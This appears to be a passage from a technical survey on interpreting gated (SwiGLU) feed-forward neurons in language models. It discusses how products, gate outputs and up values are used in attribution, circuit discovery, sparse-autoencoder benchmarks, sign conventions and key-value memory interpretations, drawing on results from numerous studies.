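"Rank" is the correct token's position when the vocabulary is ordered by how strongly the down vector promotes each token. Yu and Ananiadou zeroed ten of Llama-7B's 352,256 neurons, and the correct token's probability fell by more than half when they chose the neurons by log-probability increase. It rose slightly when they chose them by coefficient size. They suggest that neurons with large coefficients may promote competing tokens, in which case removing them would help the correct one.

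The bottom three rankings had little chance in this test because they do not use the correct answer. The comparison shows that a large product, or even a long write, is a poor guide to which neurons support a particular answer. Yu and Ananiadou did not test the gate output or the up value, so the comparison does not show that the product is a worse measure of activity than either of them. Among the rankings that use the answer, combining the coefficient with the rank worked better than using the rank alone, so the size of the product is informative once one knows what the neuron writes.

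The scores also show how much the writes cancel out. For questions about languages, the scores of all feed-forward neurons in Llama-7B add up to 2.5, but the positive scores alone add up to 77.4. The 100 highest scores add up to 6.4, more than the total for all neurons. A list of the top contributors can therefore omit thousands of small writes that work against the answer.

The score measures the probability at the layer where the neuron writes, so it misses many neurons that mainly influence later layers. Yu and Ananiadou look for these "query neurons" separately, by comparing their down vectors with the key vectors of neurons that promote the answer. Zeroing 1,000 of them per sentence in the shallower layers of Llama-7B lowered the correct token's probability by about 95 percent, compared with 1.1 percent for random neurons.

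In a later study, *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) gave Llama-7B the prompt "3+5=" and examined neurons that help it predict "8". They report products and scores for individual neurons.

| Neuron | Coefficient | Log-probability increase | Tokens the down vector promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| layer 28, no. 3696 | 6.21 | 0.82 | 8, eight, VIII, huit, acht |
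| layer 25, no. 7164 | 8.44 | 0.31 | six, eight, acht, Four, twelve |
| layer 19, no. 5769 | 3.79 | 0.20 | eight, VIII, 8, III, huit |

The neuron in layer 25 has the largest coefficient, but its score is less than half that of the layer 28 neuron. This may be because the layer 25 neuron promotes tokens for several numbers at once, including wrong ones, while the layer 28 neuron mostly promotes different ways of writing eight. The scores also depend on what the residual stream already contains, which differs between layers.

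### Circuits made of products

A circuit is a small part of a model that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. Many researchers build circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), partly because they expect individual neurons to be too hard to interpret. SAEs are separately trained networks that re-express a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE features were unfair to neurons because they used the coordinates of the layer's output. Their own analysis instead uses the inputs to the down-projection, which in a gated layer are the products of gate and up-projection.

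Their main test is subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. A prompt such as "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have", and the paired prompt "The secretary near the cars" with "has". They used 300 such pairs per sentence type to compute an attribution for every neuron, and put the highest-scoring neurons in the circuit. They then measured the circuit's faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that remains when every neuron outside the circuit is set to its mean activation, and should be close to 1. Completeness is the share that remains when the circuit's own neurons are set to their mean activations, and should be close to 0.

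With integrated gradients, circuits made of products were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE features. Using a different attribution method, RelP, eliminated the remaining difference. With RelP, about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Arora and colleagues count a neuron once for each token position where it appears, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower.

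RelP needs one backward pass, where their version of integrated gradients used ten. It computes gradients in a simplified copy of the model that gives the same output on the current text but treats most nonlinear operations as constant multipliers. In a SwiGLU neuron, it freezes sigmoid(z) at its current value c, so the product becomes

a = c · z · u

Multiplying each factor by its own gradient gives z · (c · u) = a for the gate and u · (c · z) = a for the up value. These add up to 2a, so the attribution would double every time it passed back through a gated layer. RelP prevents this by halving the gradient at the multiplication. This "half rule" keeps the total constant and always splits it equally between the two factors. On token 3 of the earlier example, where a is −11.4, each factor gets −5.7. On token 1, with a gate of 4 and an up value of 0.1, each gets about 0.2.

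Freezing the sigmoid matters mainly when the gate is closed. At z = −4, the true slope of SiLU is about −0.05, but with the sigmoid frozen it is 0.02. An earlier neuron that pushes this gate further down therefore gets credit of opposite signs under ordinary gradients and RelP.

The 100-fold difference is evidence for treating hidden units, not output coordinates, as the parts of a circuit. It fits the inconsistent results that Liu, Chen and colleagues got when they selected only down outputs for facts. But it is not evidence for the product over the gate output. Arora and colleagues also ran a version without paired prompts that scales activations from zero and sets neurons outside the circuit to zero. In that version, attributing to s, u or a would rank the neurons within a layer identically, and zeroing any of the three would have the same effect. The choice matters in their main experiment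 because it uses differences between paired prompts and replaces activations with means.

They also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The method found 257 neurons, and they picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons for saying a capital. Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron in layer 23 made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

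The hand-picked groups make the circuit look tidier than the full list of 257 would, and the researchers chose the factor for each group separately. The single-neuron experiment is stronger evidence because they applied the same range of factors to every question.

Arora and colleagues label each neuron with the sign of its product and use separate descriptions for positive and negative activations. Neuron 12056 in layer 19 is negative on English plural subjects such as "they" and, less cleanly, positive on Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". The split between these two uses is not arbitrary, although the choice of which one gets the plus sign is. A study that collected only the highest products would miss the neuron's response to English plural subjects.

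### Benchmarks designed for sparse autoencoders

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, ask how a model's own neurons score on SAEBench, a set of tests for SAE features. For gated layers, they also use the product as the activation. They call the input matrix inside the Swish function K, for key, and the linear one the gating matrix, which is easy to misread.

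One of the tests, sparse probing, measures how accurately a classifier can recognise properties such as sentiment from the features. The scores below are for a middle layer of each model.

| Features | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.846 | 0.879 |
| products | 0.827 | 0.876 |
| products × length of down vector | 0.826 | 0.876 |
| ten largest products, others set to zero | 0.768 | 0.832 |
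| same layer in a model with random weights | 0.798 | 0.837 |

The products score almost as well as the SAE features, but a model with random weights scores only somewhat lower. Much of the score must therefore come from information about the input that even untrained layers preserve. Another test, absorption, measures how many features it takes to represent one simple concept, such as words that start with S, and lower scores are better. SAE features scored 0.087 in Gemma and 0.097 in Llama, and products scored 0.000 in both. The random models scored 0.007 and 0.002, so a low absorption score doesn't show that the neurons are meaningful.

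Weighting the products by the length of the down vector changed practically nothing, as one would expect if down vectors within a layer have similar lengths. Similar lengths would make the weighting less important for comparing neurons in the same layer, but this result does not show that neurons from different layers are comparable without it.

The sign of the product causes more trouble. Ye and colleagues count a feature as active when its value is above zero, and in one of their tests a language model summarises the texts on which that happens. This works for SAE features, because the ReLU in an SAE never produces a negative number. But a SwiGLU neuron can write just as strongly when the product is negative, so the benchmark describes only one sign of each neuron's activation, and which sign that is depends on chance.

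The same problem may affect the ten-neuron version. Ye and colleagues describe it as keeping the largest activations, and the ten neurons reproduce only 16 percent of the variance of the layer's output in Gemma and 24 percent in Llama. If "largest" means highest rather than largest in absolute value, the method discards the strongest negative writes, and keeping them would raise both percentages.

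### Changing the product directly

Intervening on the product a is more practical than intervening on either factor, because changing a by a given amount shifts the layer's output by the same vector on any text. Ahmad and colleagues rely on this when they vary a neuron's activation between its values on a true and a false statement. Replacing the product with its value on the partner prompt carries over the change in both factors. Replacing only the gate output would combine one prompt's gate with the other prompt's up value, and the resulting product might not occur on either prompt.

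They measured how strongly each of four models prefers the correct answer, "true" or "false", on statements it judges correctly. In Llama 3 8B, replacing the activation of one neuron in layer 18 with its activation from the partner prompt removed 52.7 percent of this preference. In Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, two neurons together accounted for 53.9 to 56.6 percent.

Ahmad and colleagues also selected neurons and other components whose most promoted or suppressed tokens included words about truth or falsity. Some of these components had no effect on the model's verdict, and others worked against the correct one, so the direction of the down vector isn't sufficient by itself either. Of the 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion to the main neurons' signal. For 52 of them, the change went in the opposite direction,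 so they partly compensated when the researchers removed the signal.

### Predicting factual errors

The studies so far use the product as it is. Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, subtract another number from it. They wanted to predict whether a model's answer to a question would be wrong, using neuron activations on the last token of the prompt, which comes after the question itself. They write z for the product a, u_g for the gate pre-activation z, and u_u for the up value u. For each neuron they compute a difference

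δ = a − reference

where the reference is z, u or z · u. They then score the neuron by how far its average δ before wrong answers lies from its average before correct ones, multiplied by the length of the down vector:

score = |mean δ (wrong) − mean δ (correct)| · length of d

The length makes this a distance in the residual stream. Of the three references, z · u is the product without the nonlinearity on the gate.

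To compare the references, Derogar Odolou and colleagues used 8,000 factual prompts per model. For each reference, they selected as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates, about 4,000, and trained a linear classifier on the values of δ times the length. The table gives the classifier's AUROC, the probability that it rates a random wrong answer as riskier than a random correct one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

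| Difference, in their symbols | With a, z and u | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z − u_g | a − z | 0.825 ± 0.006 | 0.738 ± 0.012 | 0.753 ± 0.003 |
| z − u_u | a − u | 0.822 ± 0.006 | 0.728 ± 0.007 | 0.757 ± 0.008 |
| z − u_g · u_u | a − z · u | 0.779 ± 0.004 | 0.732 ± 0.005 | 0.737 ± 0.004 |

The scores for a − z and a − u differ by 0.003, 0.010 and 0.004, no more than the variation between the three rounds of testing, and the one that scores higher in Llama scores lower in Mistral and Qwen. Derogar Odolou and colleagues chose a − z for the rest of the study, but these scores show no real advantage over a − u. Only the lower score of a − z · u in Mistral, and to a lesser extent in Llama, stands out from the noise. This may be because a − z · u is close to zero when the gate is wide open. On token 3 of the earlier example, the product is −11.4 and z · u is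 −12, so δ is only about 0.6 even though the neuron's write is very large.

The comparison doesn't include the plain product a, and the first two differences may reflect the subtracted numbers more than a. When the gate is negative, a is at most 0.28 times the size of the up value u, so a − u is mostly −u. When a is small, a − z is also close to −z. If most gates are closed on the last token, the nearly equal scores would mean that the gates and the up values predict errors about equally well.

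Another weakness of the chosen difference, a − z, is that it combines the product, whose sign is arbitrary, with the gate, whose sign is fixed. On token 3, a − z is −14.4, but in the sign-reversed twin it is 8.4. The ranking by a − z can therefore differ between two copies of a model that compute the same function. The other two differences only change sign in the twin, which affects neither the score nor what a linear classifier can learn.

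The choice of neurons also mattered little. Random sets of the same size scored 0.829 in Mistral, 0.753 in Qwen and 0.768 in Llama, slightly higher than the selected neurons in all three. On TriviaQA questions, however, smaller sets of 4 to 256 selected neurons always did better than the average random set from the same layers, and the smallest sets had the largest advantage. Derogar Odolou and colleagues conclude that many neurons carry information about upcoming errors. They did not change any activations, so the results do not show that the selected neurons cause the errors.

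### What the product hides

The main objection to reading only the product is that it shows how strongly a neuron writes but not why. A gate output of 4 and an up value of 0.1 give a product of 0.4, and so do a gate output of 0.1 and an up value of 4. The gate responds strongly to the text in the first case and barely at all in the second. A product near zero is just as ambiguous, because either factor may be near zero.

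This matters when a researcher wants to know what activates a neuron. In the arithmetic study, Yu and Ananiadou switched off an attention head in layer 17, and the coefficient of the "eight" neuron in layer 28 fell from 6.21 to 0.95. The head may have helped to open the neuron's gate, supplied part of its up value, or both, and we can't tell which from the coefficient. We can't tell from RelP either, because the half rule always gives both factors equal credit.

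Zero-ablation cannot separate the effects of the gate and the up-projection, because setting either factor to zero removes the neuron's entire output. Replacing one factor with a nonzero average can separate them. Suppose two neurons have the following values on a pair of prompts.

| | s, prompts 1 and 2 | u, prompts 1 and 2 | a, prompts 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 2 and 2 | 3 and 1 | 6 and 2 |
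| Neuron B | 3 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 6 and 2 |

On each prompt, neurons A and B have the same product. If we replace the gate output with its average over the two prompts, which is 2 for both neurons, neuron A's product still differs between the prompts, but neuron B's is 4 on both. If we instead replace the up value with its average, neuron B's product still differs between the prompts, but neuron A's does not.

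*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) applies this test to whole layers of small models, including Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. In a band of layers, the experiment replaces either the gate outputs or the up values on the last token with their averages over a pair of prompts, and leaves the other factor unchanged. The paper attributes the difference between the two classes of prompt mainly to the up values, a result that could not have been found by replacing only the products.

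The paper interprets the result to mean that the gate controls how much passes and the up value determines what passes. This can't be literally true of a single neuron, because both factors scale the same fixed down vector. The up value can freely reverse the direction of the write, while a negative gate output can reverse it only weakly. The result also describes thousands of neurons together on one kind of task, so the gate may still carry the distinction in some individual neurons.

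## Neurons described by the signs of both factors

Sorting tokens by the signs of the gate pre-activation z and the up value u before looking at any examples preserves information that is lost in the product a. Gerstner and Schütze built GLUScope to do this. The neuron they describe in most detail is easiest to understand when its gate is closed.

### Four sign combinations

| z | u | Product a | Size of the product |
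|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | positive | no limit |
| positive | negative | negative | no limit |
| negative | positive | negative | at most 0.28 times the size of u |
| negative | negative | positive | at most 0.28 times the size of u |

Each sign of the product can come from two combinations of signs. A list of the highest products can mix texts on which z and u are both positive with texts on which both are negative, and the two groups may have nothing in common. The list may also miss the second group, because a closed gate keeps its products small. A list of the highest gate outputs leaves out every token with a closed gate. It also mixes tokens on which the neuron adds its down vector with tokens on which it subtracts that vector.

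To collect data for GLUScope, Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B on 45,734 texts (slightly more than 20 million tokens) drawn at random from the model's training data. They counted how often each sign combination occurred for each of the model's 352,256 neurons. For each combination, they stored the averages of z, s, u and a, and the 16 texts with the most extreme values of each. A text can appear only once in a list, so one repetitive document cannot fill it. The run took about five days on a single GPU. The website shows only a few neurons, but anyone can make a page for another neuron from the stored data in under a minute.

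### A neuron for "again"

Neuron 31.9634 is in the last of the model's 32 layers. Its down vector closely matches the output embedding of "again" and a few similar tokens, so a positive product makes "again" more likely. In GLUScope, its gate and up vectors both point roughly opposite to the down vector.

| z | u | Share of tokens | Strongest product | Pattern in the top examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
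| positive | negative | 67.7% | −5.12 | the next token is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| negative | negative | 17.34% | 1.58 | "again" is the next token or a plausible one |
| positive | positive | 15% together with the row below | 3.48 | none obvious |
| negative | positive | see above | – | none obvious |

The neuron's highest product is on the word "door", followed by "often". The next-highest is on the end of "volcanoes", followed by "body". The examples related to "again", such as "once" in "once again", have products of at most 1.58, which is too low to be among the highest. Someone who looked only at the highest products would probably conclude that the neuron has no clear function.

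On such a token, the input already points somewhat towards "again", so z and u are both negative. The gate output is then slightly negative too, and multiplying it by u gives a positive product, so the neuron makes "again" even more likely. Since the gate output cannot go below −0.278, a product of 1.58 requires u to be −5.7 or lower.

This reinforcement fades when the input points strongly towards "again", so a neuron of this kind strengthens a weak prediction but has almost no effect on a strong one. If z and u are equal, for example, their product is 0.27 when both are −1, 0.48 at −2, 0.29 at −4 and only 0.02 at −8.

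When the gate is open and the up value is negative, the neuron makes "again" less likely. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) suggest that this prevents the model from predicting "again" where a related word such as "meanwhile" belongs.

### The same neuron with the signs reversed

That earlier paper reports the same neuron with different signs.

| | 2025 paper | GLUScope |
|---|---|---|
| Gate vector | away from "again" | away from "again" |
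| Up vector | towards "again" | away from "again" |
| Down vector | away from "again" | towards "again" |
| Strongest product before "meanwhile" | 5.12 | −5.12 |
| Strongest product on "door" | −3.48 | 3.48 |
| Signs of z, u and a where "again" is plausible | −, +, − | −, −, + |
| Effect on "again" in those places | more likely | more likely |

The products have the same sizes, and the only signs that differ are those flipped by reversing both the up and down vectors, which leaves the neuron's effect on the residual stream unchanged.

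The reversal probably comes from a step that Gerstner and Schütze apply to the weights before analysing them, which they take from a later version of their paper. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, describe that version as classifying neurons "with the gate's sign gauged away", meaning that a convention removes the arbitrary sign. A simple convention could be to flip the up and down vectors whenever the cosine between the gate and up vectors is negative. This neuron's cosine was −0.72 in the 2025 paper, so the rule would make it positive, which agrees with GLUScope. The exact rule is an inference, but the numbers leave little doubt about the reversal.

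"Positive activation" therefore means different things in the two accounts. With the 2025 signs, the highest products occur before "meanwhile", and the neuron looks interpretable. With the GLUScope signs, they occur on "door" and "volcanoes". The product is positive on 17 to 32 percent of tokens with the GLUScope signs and on 68 to 83 percent with the 2025 signs. The gate is positive equally often in both.

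A fixed convention makes results reproducible, but it doesn't give the positive sign a meaning. It is also fragile for most neurons, because their gate and up vectors are nearly perpendicular. If the cosine between the two vectors is 0.01, a little more training could make it −0.01, and the convention would then reverse the sign of every product.

The weights are also a poor predictor of which signs occur together. With a cosine of 0.72 between their weight vectors, z and u would have the same sign about 75 percent of the time if inputs pointed in random directions. But on real text they have opposite signs at least 67.7 percent of the time. A likely reason is that the inputs share a component that raises z and lowers u.

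Gerstner and Schütze picked this neuron by hand. They looked for neurons that strongly promote or suppress a few specific tokens and chose ones they expected to be interpretable. Such neurons are mostly in the last layers. By their thresholds, only 243 neurons in the model are like this one in having all three vectors close to one line, with the up and down vectors opposed. They didn't switch the neuron off, so it is unclear how much the model's predictions of "again" depend on it.

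### Removing negative gate values

The experiment in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* used "Wasserstein neurons", whose values of z over a sample of Wikipedia text are far from normally distributed. To find them, the researchers rescaled each neuron's values to a mean of zero and a variance of one, then measured the Wasserstein distance to a normal distribution, which is how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The neurons with the largest distances tend to have very different values of z on similar inputs. Selecting neurons directly by that tendency gave mostly the same list.

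In each layer, the researchers took the top 1 percent of neurons (about 143 of 14,336 in Llama 3.1 8B) and replaced z with zero wherever it was negative. This removes everything these neurons write when the gate is closed, whatever the sign of the up value, and leaves what they write when the gate is open unchanged. The selection does not depend on the up value.

The first control applied the same change to a random 1 percent of neurons, with results averaged over ten draws. The second applied it to the neurons whose distributions were closest to normal, adding neurons until perplexity rose as much as with the Wasserstein neurons. This took 40 percent of all neurons in Llama, 50 percent in Mistral 7B and 20 percent in Qwen3 8B.

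They tested grammar with BLiMP and TSE, two sets of sentence pairs in which the model should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability. BLiMP covers a wide range of grammar, while TSE focuses on dependencies such as subject-verb agreement. Random guessing scores 50 percent on either. The "other" rows below are averages over eight benchmarks of science, common sense, reading and truthfulness.

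| Model | Test | Unchanged | 1% Wasserstein | Matched perplexity | 1% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| | other | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 | 73.9 |
| Mistral 7B | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| | other | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
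| | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |
| | other | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 | 74.8 |

Changing only the negative gate values of 1% of neurons reduced TSE accuracy almost to chance in Llama and Mistral. Changing far more neurons with near-normal distributions left TSE accuracy intact but did more damage on the other benchmarks, so general damage to the model can't explain the drop in TSE accuracy. BLiMP accuracy fell by only 4 to 5 points, so the models still handled most of the grammar it covers.

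The separation is weaker in Qwen. TSE fell by 6 points with the Wasserstein neurons and by 2 with the matched control, while the other benchmarks fell by about the same amount in both cases. Qwen therefore shows only part of the overall pattern, which the paper describes as a double dissociation between syntax and other abilities.

In another experiment, they reversed the sign of the negative gate outputs instead of zeroing them. Doing this to the top 2 percent of neurons raised perplexity from 6.5 to 2,277, whereas zeroing the negative values of 2 percent roughly doubled it in Llama and Mistral. They conclude that the sign itself carries essential information. This is plausible, but reversing a gate output also changes it by twice as much as zeroing it does.

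Zeroing the positive values of the same neurons did more damage than zeroing the negative ones, so open gates still matter more. Replacing SiLU with ReLU for positive inputs only made almost no difference.

It is less clear how the negative side helps with grammar. The researchers propose that Wasserstein neurons separate similar inputs by giving them different negative values. In one neuron of Pythia 1.4B, a model without gated layers, eight of the ten most strongly separated pairs of tokens had two negative values. But the researchers measured this separation before the nonlinearity. With SiLU, z = −0.5 and z = −2.5 both give a gate output of about −0.19, so two tokens that are far apart in z can have the same gate output. In Llama, the most separated pairs usually had one positive and one negative value. The intervention did more damage in layers with more pairs of negative values, but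 the researchers note that zeroing negative values is bound to affect such pairs most.

The intervention also removes the average contribution these neurons make when their gates are closed. If later layers rely on this roughly constant contribution, removing it could do harm even if the differences between negative values carry no information. Replacing each negative gate output with the neuron's average negative gate output would test this, although the up value would still vary.

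### Closed gates in whole layers

Wasserstein neurons are a small selected group, but Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, find that closed gates have a substantial effect across whole layers. They started from the observation that the outputs of neighbouring layers partly cancel, and they trace most of this cancellation to the small negative values of SiLU and GELU. An earlier study had suggested that one layer writes candidate features and the next removes the irrelevant ones.

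Suppose a neuron's down vector points in the same direction as its up vector, and its gate output is −0.2 on two tokens. On the first token, the up value is 5, so the input points along the up vector. The product is −1, and the neuron subtracts from that direction. On the second token, the up value is −5, so the input points away from the up vector. The product is 1, and the neuron adds to that direction. The neuron dampens the input along the up vector in both cases, but GLUScope would list the two tokens under different sign combinations.

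The "again" neuron does the reverse. Its up and down vectors point in opposite directions, so it strengthens what it reads when its gate is closed. Gerstner and Schütze found that the gates of such neurons tend to be open more often than those of neurons whose up and down vectors point the same way. This may help explain why the net effect of closed gates is to dampen.

To measure the dampening, Dam and Gopalakrishnan removed the previous layer's write from a feed-forward layer's input and recorded how much the layer's output along that write changed. In ten gated models, neurons with closed gates accounted for 71 to 140 percent of the effect. A figure above 100 percent means the open gates worked in the opposite direction. When they set one layer's closed gates to zero without changing its input, the cosine between the two layers' writes went from −0.18 to −0.03 in one case and from −0.22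 to 0.03 in another.

Most of this dampening depends little on what the previous layer wrote. In the nine models that showed cancellation in this test, the next layer dampened what the previous layer actually wrote only 1.11 to 1.26 times as much as a random vector of the same length. Closed gates can therefore have a large combined effect without carrying much information about the text. The loss of general dampening is unlikely to explain the grammar result, because the matched control in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* closed off the negative side of many more neurons and left TSE performance intact in two of the three models.

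### Counting only open gates

LAPE and similar scores count a neuron as active only when its gate is positive. Under this rule, neuron 31.9634 would count as active on the tokens before "meanwhile" but not on those where "again" is likely to follow. This would exclude the neuron's most interpretable behaviour, whichever sign convention one uses.

The rule is still reasonable for finding strong writes. Closed gates let so little through that the rule will probably miss few of the neurons with the largest effects on a language.

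It is a worse guide to whether a neuron is doing anything, because Dam and Gopalakrishnan's results show that small writes from many neurons with closed gates can add up. A low activation probability in French therefore doesn't mean that the model can do without the neuron on French text. Repeating Tang and colleagues' ablations with only the negative gate values set to zero would measure the contribution that LAPE leaves out.

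A researcher could also compute a separate activation probability for each of the four sign combinations in each language. Flipping the signs of a neuron's up and down vectors would then only swap the labels of the positive and negative up values, so a search that treats both labels alike would find the same neurons with either choice of signs. It could also find neurons that respond to a language only when the gate value is negative. However, the rarer combinations need more text for a reliable estimate, and with four scores per neuron, more neurons will look language-specific by chance.

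## Which weight vector acts as the key

Researchers who describe SwiGLU neurons as entries in a key-value memory disagree about which input weight vector is the key. Some name the gate vector, some the up vector, and some both together. The choice matters because the key is meant to be the pattern a neuron responds to.

### Three meanings of "key"

Part of the disagreement is over what "key" means. Geva and colleagues use it for an input weight vector, which is the same for every text. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) uses it for a number, the product a, which changes with every token. Geva and colleagues call this kind of number the memory coefficient.

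In model editing, where researchers change a fact by changing a model's weights, the key is a whole vector of activations. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats the output matrix W of a feed-forward layer as the memory. The key is the input to W on one token, with one entry per neuron, and the value is the layer's whole output. Meng and colleagues note that this differs from Geva and colleagues' view of each neuron as a separate memory.

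To replace a fact, ROME takes the key k* at the last token of the subject. It searches by gradient descent for an output v* that would make the model give the new answer, then adds a rank-one matrix Δ to W so that

(W + Δ) · k* ≈ v*

In a SwiGLU layer, the input to the down-projection is the elementwise product of the activated gate and the up-projection's output, so the editing method *MuEdit* (2026) takes its key from this gated transformation. Such an edit leaves the gate and up matrices unchanged, so its success isn't evidence of which one contains the keys in Geva and colleagues' sense. This kind of edit only needs a linear map, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to Mamba, a non-transformer language model architecture.

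The substantive dispute is about input weight vectors.

### The case for the gate vector

Only the gate pre-activation z passes through a nonlinearity. In an ordinary layer, the nonlinearity makes a key selective by letting the value through when the input matches the key well and blocking it when the match is poor. In a SwiGLU neuron, SiLU does this based on the input's match with the gate vector.

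Holding one factor constant makes the difference concrete. If the up value is always c, the neuron writes

SiLU(gate vector · x) · (c · down vector)

This is an ordinary neuron whose key is the gate vector and whose value is c times the down vector. If the gate output is always c instead, the neuron writes

c · (up vector · x) · (down vector)

This is linear in the input, so a whole layer of such neurons reduces to a single matrix. When the input points away from the up vector, the neuron still writes, but with the opposite sign.

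The gate's sign is also meaningful, while the up value's sign is arbitrary, so "the texts that best match the key" is well defined only for the gate vector. This may be why Liu, Chen and colleagues found relation neurons with gate outputs but not with up values. When the gate is negative, the product is at most 0.28 times the up value in magnitude, so nearly all strong writes need a positive gate.

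In *STEM*, Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models that come close to the first of these two cases. They replaced the up-projection in some layers with a lookup table that stores one number per neuron for each token in the vocabulary. The up value then depends on the current token but not on its context. For any given token, the layer is exactly an ordinary key-value layer with the gate vectors as keys.

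They also tried replacing the gate projection with a table. The figures below are average accuracies on eight common-sense tests, for models based on a 350-million-parameter design with one third of the feed-forward layers changed.

| Model | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| unchanged | 49.72 |
| up-projection replaced | 50.90 |
| gate-projection replaced | 49.10 |

Sadhukhan and colleagues conclude that the gate needs to depend on context. The tables roughly triple the total parameter count, so comparing the two modified models with each other is more informative than comparing either with the original. The result is less clear on individual tests, because the model without a gate projection scored higher on three of the eight.

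They also replaced the up-projection in every layer except the first, and this model averaged 53.43 percent. So language models can work well when their feed-forward layers read context almost entirely through the gate vectors. However, most of this model's 3.25 billion parameters were in the tables, and models trained with ordinary up-projections may use those projections differently.

### The up vector as key

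Sadhukhan and colleagues describe the up-projection as producing the address for looking up a value. They describe the gate not as the main key but as a "second set of keys" that strengthens or weakens each entry. They start from an ordinary layer and call its single input matrix the up-projection. SwiGLU uses the same name for the branch without a nonlinearity, which may be one reason the label "key" carried over to that branch.

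Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, assign the roles more firmly. They treat each neuron's up vector as its key, its down vector as its value, and the gate as a learned function that reweights the keys. For an input q, their memory coefficient is

(up vector · q) × gate output

This is the same product a. Calling the gate output the weight and the up value the match doesn't change the calculation, so any support for this assignment has to come from experiments.

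The experiments use a new architecture in which feed-forward layers take only the current token's embedding as input, without any context from attention. Each layer therefore has only about 128,000 possible inputs, one for each token in the vocabulary. Jaiswal and colleagues computed every neuron's coefficient for each token and grouped the tokens with similar coefficients. Some groups consisted of punctuation marks, others of personal names or places.

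This result doesn't favour the up vector over the gate vector, because tokens with similar meanings often have similar embeddings, and multiplying similar embeddings by either matrix tends to give similar results. They didn't repeat the clustering with gate outputs. It is also unclear whether they clustered the up values or the products, because they define a coefficient that includes the gate's reweighting but use the symbol for the unweighted one in the next formula.

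In another experiment, Jaiswal and colleagues multiplied the output of the feed-forward layers by a factor between 0.5 and 1. At 0.5, accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, fell from 36 to 11 percent, while accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell only from 70 to 68 percent. They conclude that these layers matter more for recalling information than for reasoning. Scaling the whole output affects the gate and up vectors equally, so this experiment also can't test their assumption that the up vector is the key.

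Work on faster inference provides better evidence that the up value matters. In *SGA-Sparse*, Yin and Li (2026) kept only a fixed share of each layer's neurons on each token, ranking them by the size of either the gate output or the up value. In Llama 3.2 3B without further training, keeping the top 15 percent by up value gave an average accuracy 9.8 percentage points higher than ranking by gate output. At 25 percent, the difference was 12.9 points.

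Yin and Li's explanation is that ranking by the gate discards neurons with a small gate output and a large up value. Ranking by the up value also discards neurons with a small up value and a large gate output, so the difference must depend on how the two values are distributed in trained models.

The up value's advantage also disappeared when Yin and Li trained the model with only the selected neurons active. At 25 percent, the two rankings became equally good. At 15 percent, the gate ranking overtook the up ranking after about 2.5 billion tokens and led by 1.5 points after 10 billion. The advantage therefore depends on the particular weights and does not follow from the SwiGLU formula.

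Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, found little difference between the two under milder pruning. They measured how many of the smallest values they could set to zero while keeping 99 percent of a model's accuracy. The number was similar for gate outputs and up values except in the largest models, and it was generally highest for their products. Yin and Li likewise saw a substantial gap only when they removed at least half of the neurons.

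These studies compare different neurons on the same token, but a key describes how one neuron responds to different texts. So the up value could be a good guide to which neurons matter most on a token even if the gate vector best describes when each neuron turns on.

### Both vectors as the key

*Masked Gated Linear Unit* (2025) reports a perplexity of 27.0 when the gate and up matrices are identical, compared with 23.6 for ordinary SwiGLU and 25.6 for an ungated GELU layer. If one vector were enough to describe what activates a neuron, a model might manage with a shared matrix. However, sharing also removes a matrix of weights, which may explain part of the higher perplexity. It also makes z and u equal, so the product is never negative and a neuron can no longer subtract its down vector.

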